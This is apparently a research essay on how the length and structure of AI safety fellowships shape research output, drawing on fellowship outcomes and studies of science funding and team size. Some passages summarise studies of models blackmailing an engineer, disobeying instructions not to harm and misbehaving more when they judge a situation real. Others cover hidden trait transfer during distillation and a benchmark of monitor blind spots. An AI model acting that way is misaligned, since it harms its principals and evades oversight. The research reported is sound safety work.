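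For circuit tracing, Anthropic's staff had developed a way to draw "attribution graphs", which show some of the steps a model takes internally to reach an answer, and published it in March 2025. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then wrote a software library that makes these graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes how users can also change a feature inside the model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Another organisation, Decode Research, built the website for exploring the graphs. For Google's Gemma model, the fellows used components that the GemmaScope project had already trained, much as the LASR Labs team did for its spelling project.

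Eleven weeks was therefore enough to turn a finished method into a tool that other researchers could use. The project was useful and carried little risk, since the method already worked on Anthropic's models. It is unclear when Hanna and Piotrowski started, but they probably had little head start, because the method came out in the month the pilot began.

The agentic misalignment study, which the newsletter The Donut (2025) covered on 23 June, put 16 models into simulated companies. The June release extended a known result to other companies' models. As Willison points out in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic had already described a model blackmailing an engineer in the Claude 4 system card, its published account of how that model behaved in testing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first family of models Anthropic assessed for alignment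 during training, and that this was one of the problems it found. The fellows may have helped to find it.

The extension did produce new findings. Lynch, Wright and colleagues report that models often disobeyed direct instructions not to do harm. In another experiment, they told Claude to decide before acting whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more when it concluded the situation was real. This makes the main result harder to dismiss as a model playing along with an obvious test.

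MATS lists three of the study's authors, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and Caleb Larson, as alumni, so two fellowships now count the same paper. The three had presumably learned a good deal before the pilot began, and an inexperienced team might not have managed a study of this size in 14 weeks.

Two of the October releases suggest that some projects took six months or more. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 queries that force a model to choose between two values in its developer's guidelines. They found thousands of cases where the guidelines contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. Jifan Zhang was an Anthropic fellow, possibly in the pilot, which ended about six weeks before the paper came out. Anthropic credits the other release, Petri, to fellows as well, but doesn't say which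 cohort they were in.

The well-known projects may have been quicker than average, because early results have had more time to become famous and Anthropic picks which ones to mention in its advertising. A fellow who published in June also had three months left for something else. The dates are good evidence that a six-month term doesn't prevent quick projects, but weaker evidence that most of the pilot's projects were quick.

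### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the most useful of these projects to follow, because it was risky and still came out within about 20 weeks. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, a process called distillation, and filter out answers they don't want the new model to copy. The fellows set out to learn whether the new model could pick up a trait from the old one even when the data was unrelated to that trait.

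In the basic test, described in the first section, a student model picked up a preference for owls from a teacher's lists of numbers. The team gave the teacher its preference through instructions or further training, and threw out any numbers that broke a strict format. The team originally planned to use eagles, according to Get the Check Pod's *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*. They switched to owls because people associate fewer things with them, which left less room for a hidden clue.

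Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems step by step. As a control for the result with misaligned teachers, the team trained students on similar data from ordinary teachers, and these students did not become misaligned. The effect disappeared when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and the student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

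In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the filter, which removed numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911, could have missed others. Alex Cloud, one of the fellows, replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't identify which ones went with a trait. The test with Qwen seems to be stronger evidence against the objection. If the numbers contained a clue about owls that any model could learn from, a different model should have learned from it too.

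The team also had a theoretical argument for why the two models need a common origin. A simplified version goes as follows. Let *d* be the small change to the base model's weights that turned it into the teacher. Let *J* be a matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the model's outputs for the training data. If the student starts from the same base model and learns to match the teacher's outputs, one small training step of size η changes its weights by about:

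s ≈ η Jᵀ J d

To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply this step by *d*:

s · d ≈ η |J d|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the training data are about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher in general, including towards its animal preferences. If the student starts from a different model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's and the argument fails. The argument also covers only one small training step and doesn't show how strong any particular trait will be, so the team still needed the experiments.

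They also tested a much simpler system, a program that recognises handwritten digits. A student that learned only from the teacher's numerical outputs could classify digits without seeing any images of them. This suggested that the effect wasn't limited to language models.

Of the two fellows, Minh Le had been an independent researcher, and Cloud had a doctorate in statistics and had worked on reinforcement learning at Amazon and a games company. According to MATS's *Alex Cloud*, his interests include distillation as a way to make models forget things. The fellows were not typical newcomers, and their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who had the original idea for the introspection paper. It isn't clear who first thought of the fellows' experiment or when. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025, about a month into the pilot, so the team must have run the experiments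 on that model in the last three months or so before publication.

The project could be both risky and quick because the risky part took little time to test. Making lists of numbers and training a small model on them probably takes days. If the student model had shown no preference for owls, the fellows could have dropped the idea with nearly all of their six months left. Most of the work came after they knew the effect existed, when they tested other kinds of data and other models, ran controls and developed the theory. A fellow with ten weeks could have taken the same initial risk, but would have had to publish with fewer experiments or finish after the fellowship ended.

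This doesn't work for every ambitious question. The introspection project may have had little to show at the end of its 12-week term, and an idea that needs months of work before the first test is much riskier for a fellow on a short contract. Programme length should matter most for such ideas, and the pilot's best-known outputs don't seem to include one.

Other researchers soon built on the result. In September 2025, Minder and colleagues at MATS included a model trained on number sequences in their study of narrow training. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, explored "token entanglement" (links inside a model between particular numbers and particular words) as a possible mechanism. *Nature* had published the original paper by April 2026, about 13 months after the pilot began. Anthropic hired both fellows, and Cloud now also co-mentors Team Shard at MATS.

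### A project from 2026

In its latest call, Anthropic also credits fellows with model spec midtraining, which it released in May 2026. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Midtraining comes after training on a huge amount of general text and before training on examples of good behaviour. The researchers trained models to understand the spec at this stage and found that the models then generalised better from the examples.

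The idea addresses a weakness of training on examples, since the same examples can fit many principles. A model that has learned to refuse to help with tax fraud may have picked up a rule about taxes, the law or dishonesty. A model that already knows the spec is more likely to learn the principle its developer intended.

This project was probably larger than the core of subliminal learning, because each comparison needs at least two stages of training and the researchers have to test the model on situations that its examples didn't cover. It was probably also safer, because a negative result would have been fairly interesting too. Companies that write these documents would want to know if teaching them to a model achieves nothing.

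The dates suggest that the project was long. The fellows who started in May 2026 had at most four weeks, so the work almost certainly came from an earlier cohort. If it came from the October 2025 round, it appeared 28 to 32 weeks after that round began, shortly after the extended fellowships ended in April. In that case, the two-month term would have led to a project of six months or more. SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of tests for finding blind spots in systems that monitor AI models, came out the same month, and Anthropic also credits it to fellows.

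Neither project provides much evidence about the four-month format. The May 2026 fellows only finished in September, and the July fellows are still working.

### Publication and hiring rates

An earlier edition of Anthropic's call gave a publication rate of over 80% for the first cohort, while the later rate of over 65% covers all fellows so far. Terms got shorter over that time, which may explain the lower rate, but several other explanations are at least as good.

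The first cohort was tiny, so its success rate could have been higher than the later cohorts' by luck. If it had 15 fellows, "over 80%" means at least 13 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 15 runs from about 60% to 98%.

A rough calculation shows how much the lag before papers appear could matter. Suppose that 80% of fellows eventually publish, but that a share *q* of them started too recently to have published anything:

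share published so far = 0.8 × (1 − q)

This equals 65% when *q* is about 19%, or 38 fellows out of 200. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each cohort, but the programme grew from about 15 fellows to over 200 in a year and a half, and the May and July 2026 cohorts could easily include more than 38 people. If so, delay alone could explain the whole fall, even if shorter terms made no difference.

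The programme has also widened beyond safety, with separate streams for security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. It is unclear whether the 200 fellows include people from every stream. Some fellows may do good work without having much to publish, for example by making training software run faster.

The change of wording from papers to "published work" could raise or lower the figure, since published work may include software, while a fellow can produce a paper and not publish it. The list of outputs isn't very precise either. The earlier call says the first cohort's work included a method for responding rapidly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but Anthropic's blog lists a paper on that subject in November 2024, a month before the programme was announced. The fellow may have done later work on the method, or Anthropic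 may be counting a collaboration from before the pilot.

Another project is hard to place because its cohort is uncertain. Rumage credits the first cohort with a study in which AI agents found ways to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The study came out on 1 December 2025, about eleven weeks after the pilot ended and six weeks into the next round. It was therefore either a slow project from the pilot or an extremely quick one from the next round.

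A fairer comparison would count, for each cohort, the fellows who had published within a year of starting. Anthropic presumably has this data but doesn't seem to have released it.

The hiring figures have changed less. Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, and over 35% of all past fellows have now done so. Over 40% of a cohort of 15 is at least seven people, while 35% of 200 would be 70. These figures have some of the same problems, since recent fellows may not have had time to join and the company's need for staff varies.

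Hiring on this scale also makes the length of a project depend less on the length of a term. A mentor can propose a question that will take more than four months, because a fellow who does well may stay to work on it, and permanent staff can continue it otherwise. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, takes up the problem that other fellows had studied during the pilot a year earlier. Le, one of its co-authors, had become a full-time employee by the time it appeared.

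## Theoretical research in three months: Dovetail and PIBBSS

Theoretical work is harder to do in a three-month term, because a mathematician with an idea for a theorem often has no quick first test like the one in the subliminal learning project. Two smaller programmes have tried it: Dovetail, a research group that works on agent foundations, and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

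Agent foundations is mathematical work on what an agent is and when people can rely on its goals. Researchers try to prove theorems about goal-directed systems in general, instead of running experiments on particular AI models.

### Dovetail's first fellowship

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, first tried mentoring with a team at AI Safety Camp in early 2024. The team asked whether a system that behaves almost optimally must work like an agent on the inside. The simple answer is no, because a huge table listing the best action for every situation would behave just as well. The team looked for conditions that would rule out these tables, such as a limit on the length of the system's description. This led them to algorithmic information theory, which deals with the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They were still learning it when the camp ended.

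That autumn Altair advertised a paid fellowship in the same field, with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He describes it in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). Fourteen people applied and he took three, plus one member of the camp team. The fellowship lasted three months in practice. By mid-February he had paid the four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is roughly 240 hours of research each.

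The fellows wrote four explainers of other people's research, two posts with original results that Altair calls small, and two posts of ideas they had not yet made mathematical. One fellow also wrote three shorter notes, but none of the fellows produced a paper. One subject they explained was the internal model principle, which *Our Writings*, a list on Dovetail's website, gives as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, another fellow, Daniel C, used a written dialogue to work out what someone would need to know to identify what a value inside a neural network refers to in the real world. He chose dialogues because he can see in conversation where other people stop following.

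Altair concluded that onboarding still takes about three months. His camp team had spent most of its term learning the background, and so did the paid fellows, even though they were more committed to the field. If he is right, then under the research-time model in the first section, a three-month term leaves no time for research and a seven-month term leaves about 15 weeks.

The three-month figure is fairly uncertain. Altair had earlier estimated that onboarding for the camp project would take about six weeks, and Dovetail gave roughly six weeks again in its call for autumn 2025. The estimates may refer to different amounts of learning, since six weeks is the time people need to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and they may need longer to do anything new with them. Each paid fellow worked 240 hours on average, or six full-time weeks, so a full-time fellow might get through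 the same material in half the time. But the camp team probably worked far fewer hours and also took about three months, which suggests that people may need time to absorb the ideas as well as hours of study.

The lack of a standard textbook route into the field is part of the problem. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic and interdisciplinary", meaning that researchers haven't settled on shared methods and borrow from several subjects. He wrote his research agenda as a set of linked pages because he found it hard to put the ideas in a single order, and a new fellow has much the same difficulty.

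### Why there were no papers

Altair explains that an empirical project can produce a coherent paper in three months even when the results are surprising. The fellow forms a hypothesis, trains a small model, runs an experiment and analyses the results. Altair thinks agent foundations research usually takes longer to produce anything worth communicating. He had seen papers come out of AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS, but thought most of those projects either centred on an experiment or had a leader, such as a professor, with enough earlier research to split off smaller pieces.

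This seems right about failure. An experiment that doesn't show the expected effect is some evidence against it, whereas a fellow who can't prove a theorem in three months may have learned only that it is hard to prove, unless they find a counterexample. Most attempts at new theorems are therefore risky by the test in the first section, because a negative result would rarely be worth publishing. But this is a difference of degree, since the empirical introspection project at Astra carried much the same risk.

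Altair also gives several reasons to doubt his explanation. He knows of people who in three months got the kind of results he wants, and he attributes the lack of papers partly to his own skill. He had not produced a result in three years of research. He encouraged fellows to write explainers because they are a good way to learn, but a good one takes a long time, and he accepts that this may have kept fellows from producing publishable work. He is also open to the argument that aiming harder for papers would have led to more results.

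He also suspects that someone else could have written papers from the same material, but thinks most of them would have wasted readers' time. The lack of papers therefore partly reflects his standards, and doesn't show that three months is too short for a theory fellowship to produce any. A programme that requires a paper, such as LASR Labs, might have produced four.

The format may also have held the fellows back. Altair let them choose what interested them most, so all four worked on different projects. They collaborated less, and he was less useful because he couldn't keep up with the technical details of four subjects. He later thought that some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project. The 1,000 hours were split among four projects, each with much less time than a MATS fellow has in ten weeks. A single team might have done better, although adding people doesn't shorten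 the time it takes to learn a definition.

### The extension and a first paper

Altair extended the fellowship by four months, expecting a much better chance of results. He doesn't seem to have published a second retrospective, so outsiders can only infer what happened from later work. Harwood, one of the first fellows, co-wrote a two-part explanation of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which limits how much a controller can reduce a system's disorder based on how much information it has about the system. He also started a Dovetail project on "natural latents", partly to practice the proofs. It isn't clear how much of this he did during the extension.

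*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* seems to be the group's first paper. It appeared in February 2026, a year after the first term ended. In it, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much someone could learn about an environment just by knowing the best way to behave in it. This is a step towards the question from the camp, because information in an agent's behaviour must come from somewhere inside the agent.

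They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each state. Every action leads to each possible next state with some probability, and the observer starts with no idea what these probabilities are. A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state, so the number of policies is:

policies = mⁿ

The agent gets a reward that depends on which state it is in, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward over time. Harwood and colleagues prove that almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and that each policy is best in an equally large share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which gives the observer this much information:

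information = log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies, and knowing the best one gives 20 bits.

The shares are equal because of a symmetry between any two policies, A and B. In any environment where A is best, the effects of their actions can be swapped in each state where they choose different ones. B then has exactly the effects that A had, so B is best in the new environment. This swap pairs each environment where A is best with one where B is best and preserves volume, so the two sets of environments are the same size.

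The result covers any reward that isn't the same in every state, and three common ways of adding up rewards over time. It applies only to a perfectly optimal agent that can see the whole state of its environment and never acts at random, conditions that no real AI system can meet in a complicated world. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores the information. They hope that results like this will eventually help people judge when they can trust an AI system in unfamiliar situations, but this one is a long way from doing that.

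Altair had already raised the question when he advertised the fellowship in September 2024. He suggested extending the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to several time steps, or to goals other than reducing disorder. The paper, *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, came out 17 months later. If Harwood was the fellow who stayed on from the camp, he had probably been working with Altair for two years by then. This timeline fits Altair's view that theory takes longer than three months, but it doesn't show how difficult the work was, because the group also had other projects. The paper was funded by a later grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder.

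### Ten weeks as a trial

Even after this, Dovetail's call for autumn 2025 offered ten weeks, half-time to full-time, with some fellows staying on for a year. Dovetail said in the call that results seem to take longer than ten weeks, and asked only for some kind of write-up by the end. A fellow who needs six weeks to catch up and two to write would have two weeks left for research.

The short term suits what Dovetail calls an extended work trial. Altair and Harwood, who now lead the group, can learn in ten weeks whether someone is worth a year's salary. A full-time fellow also gets 400 hours, more than the first cohort averaged in three months. Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another ten-week round in April, so the group seems satisfied with the arrangement.

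At least six fellows took part in the round that began in November 2025. Most described projects that would explain, compare or clarify existing ideas, such as a guide to computational mechanics (a way of finding the simplest model that predicts a process). But one, Santiago Cifuentes, had new results to present as the fellowship ended. Earlier researchers had shown that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. He extended this result to agents that sometimes act at random and to worlds they can only partly observe.

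His project is the best evidence from Dovetail that theoretical research can fit into a short fellowship. He started with a theorem that had already been proved and weakened its assumptions, which is much easier to plan than looking for the right definition of an agent.

### PIBBSS: the same three months, with more experienced fellows

PIBBSS pairs researchers, who typically have a doctorate or more experience, with mentors in AI safety. Its 2024 fellowship ran for three months in London, in the same office as LASR Labs. The 12 fellows included an assistant professor of mathematics, a biomedical researcher and a journalist. Their projects ranged from experiments on language models to the philosophy of consciousness, which allows a comparison of different kinds of research done over the same summer.

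Some of the theoretical projects made surprising progress. Magdalena Wache wrote a full mathematical account of Factored Space Models, a framework for describing causes at different levels of abstraction, such as the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. PIBBSS reports that the account reached an "impressively polished publishing state in a short time". Yevgeny Liokumovich, the assistant professor, derived further terms in a formula from singular learning theory, which some researchers use to study how neural networks learn.

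Other projects remained at an early stage. Mateusz Bagiński investigated the basic concepts behind goal-directed thinking and published a work in progress. Nadine Spychala, who worked part-time, did a preliminary study of whether measures of emergence could help with AI safety. Among the empirical fellows, Matthew Clarke found that the latents in sparse autoencoders tend to occur together instead of independently, and was preparing the work for publication.

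Clarke's project fits Altair's explanation, but Wache's and Liokumovich's don't. Both were mathematical, and both produced something substantial in three months. Like Cifuentes, Wache and Liokumovich started from work that other people had already made precise. Factored Space Models developed from an earlier framework, finite factored sets, and Liokumovich extended a known formula. Bagiński was still trying to work out what the concepts should be. This suggests that the maturity of the question matters more than whether the research is theoretical or empirical.

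Experience probably helped too. PIBBSS credits the more complete results in 2024 to having more senior fellows, though the 2024 projects also involved present-day AI systems more often than the 2023 ones. The comparison with Dovetail isn't quite fair, because a PIBBSS fellow working full-time would have had about 520 hours, more than twice the average for Altair's fellows. PIBBSS also wrote the account itself and chose which results to highlight.

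### Who needs one or two years

In January 2024, PIBBSS started an affiliate programme to support research for longer than a summer. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 that year, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that 12 to 24 months would be ideal for training "Connectors", his term for people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new fields of research. He did not claim that every theoretical project needs that long.

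Kidd gave other reasons why MATS, which then had a ten-week term and a four-month extension, was a poor place to train Connectors. It selected fellows to suit mentors' preferences rather than for their own ideas, and it mostly taught them how to carry out research, not how to come up with it. A two-year MATS with the same selection and teaching might therefore still produce few Connectors. Kidd offered no data for his estimate of 12 to 24 months, though his experience at MATS makes it somewhat credible. PIBBSS's summer fellowship is much shorter than 12 months.

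PIBBSS designed its summer fellowship to take more risks than its longer affiliate programme. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, explained in the discussion under Kidd's post that the affiliate programme aimed for lower variance and tended to match the tastes of the staff who supported it. The summer fellowship aimed for higher variance, and mentors made the final choices. This is sensible if supporting someone for longer costs more, since the organisers will want better evidence that it will work. So a longer programme can end up with safer projects because of how it chooses people.

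### More time or more feedback

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, explained slow theoretical progress differently. She wasn't entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because researchers didn't have to turn abstract ideas into predictions about a real system. Without such predictions, she argued, theorists can't easily tell which question to take up next or whether they are making progress. She still wanted ambitious theory, but she wanted researchers to look for ways to test it, and favoured having empirical machine learning in about 10–15% of the fellowship's projects.

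If Ammann is right, a longer term could just give a fellow more time to go in the wrong direction. Altair's plan depends more on time, because Dovetail's research is entirely mathematical. Proofs provide feedback, since a theorem is either proved or not, but they can't show that the definitions describe anything that matters for real AI systems.

Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that great theorists such as Darwin, Carnot and Shannon relied much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances around them. He agreed that new fields can use unfamiliar kinds of evidence, but rejected the idea that researchers need to spend a long time on philosophy before looking at any evidence.

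Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics is Ammann's main example of what PIBBSS can do for a theory. With PIBBSS's support, Shai and his colleagues developed the approach into a way of studying what neural networks represent. However, Ammann says their ideas were already relatively mature when PIBBSS began to help. She would like it to support ideas at a much earlier stage, and Shai's success is less useful for estimating how long those would take.

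## What studies of science funding and teams show

Data from fellowships alone can't show whether slow research needs more time or better feedback, because each programme has had few cohorts and the programmes differ in several ways. Economists have studied a similar question about research grants, with larger samples and better comparisons, and other researchers have studied how a team's size relates to what it publishes. Most of this work is about established scientists with years of funding, so it's unclear which results would apply to a newcomer with ten weeks.

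### Long grants that tolerate failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2011) compared two groups of American biologists. One had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that urges its scientists to take risks. The other relied mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder.

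HHMI picks scientists who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each person's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree and type of lab, among other things. They then dropped 49 people with no good counterpart in the other group. In one comparison, each remaining prize winner counted in proportion to:

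weight = p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of an appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 0.11. The comparison therefore relies mostly on prize winners who resembled HHMI scientists. The preferred estimate applies similar weights to the change in each person's output over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as willingness to take risks.

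On that estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and almost doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, relative to other papers from the same year, than anything they had written before. One would expect more hits and more flops from people who take more risks. The pattern is harder to explain if HHMI simply chose better scientists.

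But the two funders differed in much more than the length of their grants:

| | NIH | HHMI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 years | 5 years |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| After a refusal | Funding stops | Two more years of funding |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| What it funds | A particular project | A person |

HHMI scientists got all of these advantages together, along with generous budgets, so the study can't show what a five-year grant with a harsh review or a three-year grant with a lenient one would have done. Manso's model, the theory behind the study, suggests that length and tolerance work together. In the model, people explore when early failure is penalized lightly and later success is rewarded. A long grant with a harsh early review still penalizes early failure, and a lenient grant that ends too soon leaves too little time for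 later success to be rewarded.

The benefits also took years to appear. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, long after every fellowship in this comparison would have ended.

HHMI's tolerance of failure seems easier for a short fellowship to copy than its five-year horizon. A ten-week programme can accept a negative result or let a fellow drop a bad idea. It is unclear whether this would make newcomers more adventurous, since HHMI took only exceptional scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply even to ordinary grant holders.

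### Reviews partway through

HHMI ended its support for about 16% of scientists at their first review, and for 28% of the rest at their second. MATS turns down a similar share, about a fifth, of the fellows who apply for an extension. HHMI's reviewers seem to have looked for different things at the two reviews. A scientist's publications predicted the second decision but not the first, when reviewers reportedly cared more about whether the scientist had started uncertain new projects. The analysis included only 71 scientists, so it could have missed a weak link between publications and the first decision.

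The prospect of an extension gives MATS fellows a reason to choose safer projects if reviewers reward early results. It could instead encourage riskier projects if reviewers care more about whether a fellow has started something uncertain, as HHMI's reviewers reportedly did at the first review.

A fellowship term followed by an extension is a small version of what economists call a staged grant. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) favours staging as a way to make funding productive, but also calls for more research on how the stages interact. Stages let a funder stop paying for work that isn't going well, which may save money but conflicts with tolerating early failure.

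### What professors would do with a longer grant

To separate the effect of grant length from other factors, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine they had received a grant. Its length varied at random from 2 to 10 years, and its size from $100,000 to $2 million. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from these five options: riskier projects, faster work, less familiar subjects, larger ongoing projects, or more accurate results.

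About 53% chose riskier projects, but the length of the grant made almost no difference on average. The estimates have this form:

change in share = β × ln(new length ÷ old length)

For riskier projects, β was 0.012 with a standard error of 0.016, so the true effect could easily be zero. For faster work, β was −0.056, which means that doubling a grant's length would reduce the share who prioritised speed by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%.

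Longer grants did make professors with tenure (a permanent academic post) more willing to take risks. Their β was about 0.1 higher than that of professors without tenure. Since 59% of the sample had tenure, doubling the length would lead perhaps 3 or 4 more tenured professors in 100 to choose riskier projects. These effects are small, and Myers and Tham calculate that realistic changes to grants, of 15–30%, would shift any of the choices by only 1 or 2 points.

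They suggest that professors without tenure face evaluations too soon for a longer grant to matter. This probably applies even more to fellows, who often need a job within months, including those in programmes like Astra that aim to place them in one. If so, a longer term might let fellows work more slowly without making them more willing to take risks.

However, the survey provides little evidence on whether a risky project is feasible in the time available. Even the shortest grant lasts two years, which is long enough to fail and start again. A ten-week fellowship may be too short for that. Extending a fellowship from 10 weeks to 21 could therefore matter more than extending a grant from two years to four, although both changes roughly double the length.

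Evidence on job security also comes from *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which studied the work of over 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. After getting tenure, they produced more novel and risky research but fewer highly cited papers. The change coincided with the year of tenure even among people at the same career stage, so age alone doesn't explain it.

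More risk-taking was thus associated with fewer hits after tenure but more hits at HHMI. One possible reason is that HHMI scientists still had to earn later renewals, whereas tenured professors keep their jobs regardless of results. In Manso's terms, tenure protects people from failure without adding much reward for success. Fellows are in nearly the opposite position, with a large reward for early success and little protection if a project fails.

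The professors also valued money much more than time. They would give up only about $50,000 of an average grant of roughly $780,000 to extend it by a year. But larger grants made them more likely to expand ongoing projects and, though the evidence is weaker, less likely to try new directions. If fellows respond similarly, the larger computing budgets at MATS will increase the scope of projects more than their ambition. The comparison is loose, because professors spend grants largely on salaries and equipment, while a computing budget can pay for an experiment that would otherwise be impossible.

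The survey's main weakness is that professors may not do what they say they would. Only 3.3% of those invited completed it, though they were similar to the others in funding and publications. Professors also didn't have to apply for the hypothetical grant, so the survey leaves out how a grant's terms affect who applies. Myers and Tham think this effect probably matters more than any change in how grant holders work. The same could well be true of fellowships, since someone with a job can more easily join SPAR for ten hours a week than move to Berkeley for five months.

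A fellowship could copy this design cheaply by asking new fellows to outline either a 10-week or a 20-week project, assigned at random, and having reviewers judge the outlines without knowing the assigned length. This would test only what fellows plan, but it would remove the differences in mentors, money and selection that confuse comparisons between programmes.

### Team size and disruption

The best-known evidence on team size comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, who analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to find out whether large and small teams make different kinds of contribution. They released the study in 2017 as a preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, and *Nature* published it in 2019.

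Their measure looks at whether later researchers cite a new paper alone or together with the work it built on:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. Suppose a new paper cites one earlier study, and ten later papers cite at least one of the two. If six cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the earlier study, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If two cite only the new paper, six cite both and two cite only the earlier study, the score is −0.4. The new paper has eight citations in each case, but it has mostly replaced the earlier study in the first and mostly added to it in the second.

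Wu and colleagues found that papers became less disruptive as teams grew. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. About two-thirds of the decline remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes. The decline therefore isn't simply due to inventive people preferring to work alone, but the same person may still choose larger teams for different kinds of projects.

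### The dispute over the measure

Critics argue that the measure penalises papers with long reference lists. The longer the list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which moves that later paper from A to B. A longer list also puts more papers in C, which pushes the score towards zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that the link between team size and the score was very small, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more.

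Huang and Xie (2026) report in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams also cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, disruption increased with team size. They also proposed a new measure that scores each reference separately and averages the scores. On this measure, the mean rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure ranked a randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original measure.

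Wu and two colleagues replied that the new measure makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, show that if a paper has N citations and one of its references has C, the score for that reference must satisfy:

score ≥ 1 − 2C/N

If the new paper has 100 citations and the reference has 10, the score is at least 0.8, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the new paper. Most papers have many obscure references, which can dominate the average. The original measure gave 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers negative scores, which indicate that a paper mainly developed earlier work. The new measure gave positive scores to 106 of those 107.

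Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the least disruptive 5%, which strongly develop existing ideas. This is a fairer test than deleting references, which also changes what counts as a paper's earlier work. But the result is only about the least disruptive papers, so teams could also be more likely to write highly disruptive ones.

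Both 2026 papers are preprints from October, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Until they do, the initial finding is weak evidence that a project with one fellow will be more original than a project with four.

### Applying this to fellowship teams

Even if Wu and colleagues are right about science in general, their result may not apply to AI safety. The only consistent exceptions they found were fields such as computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their data left out conference papers. Most of the fellows' papers are in those fields.

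The number of authors on a paper is also a poor indicator of a fellowship's format. A MATS project with one fellow can produce a paper with several authors, because mentors and collaborators may be listed too, while a LASR Labs paper lists at least one mentor alongside the team. Author lists from the two formats may therefore differ by only a few names, even when the work is divided very differently.

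Disruption also differs from ambition. Like any list of outputs, the disruption measure leaves out projects that never led to a paper. It also needs years of citations to be informative, and most fellowship papers are too recent for that.

Wu and colleagues' result about funding may be more relevant than their result about team size. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies, small teams developed existing ideas just as much as large teams did. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that teams may stick to the plan they were funded for. Some fellowships create similar pressures by approving projects before they start. AI Safety Camp's many unusual projects fit this explanation, since its teams are about as large as LASR's but it has little money to give.
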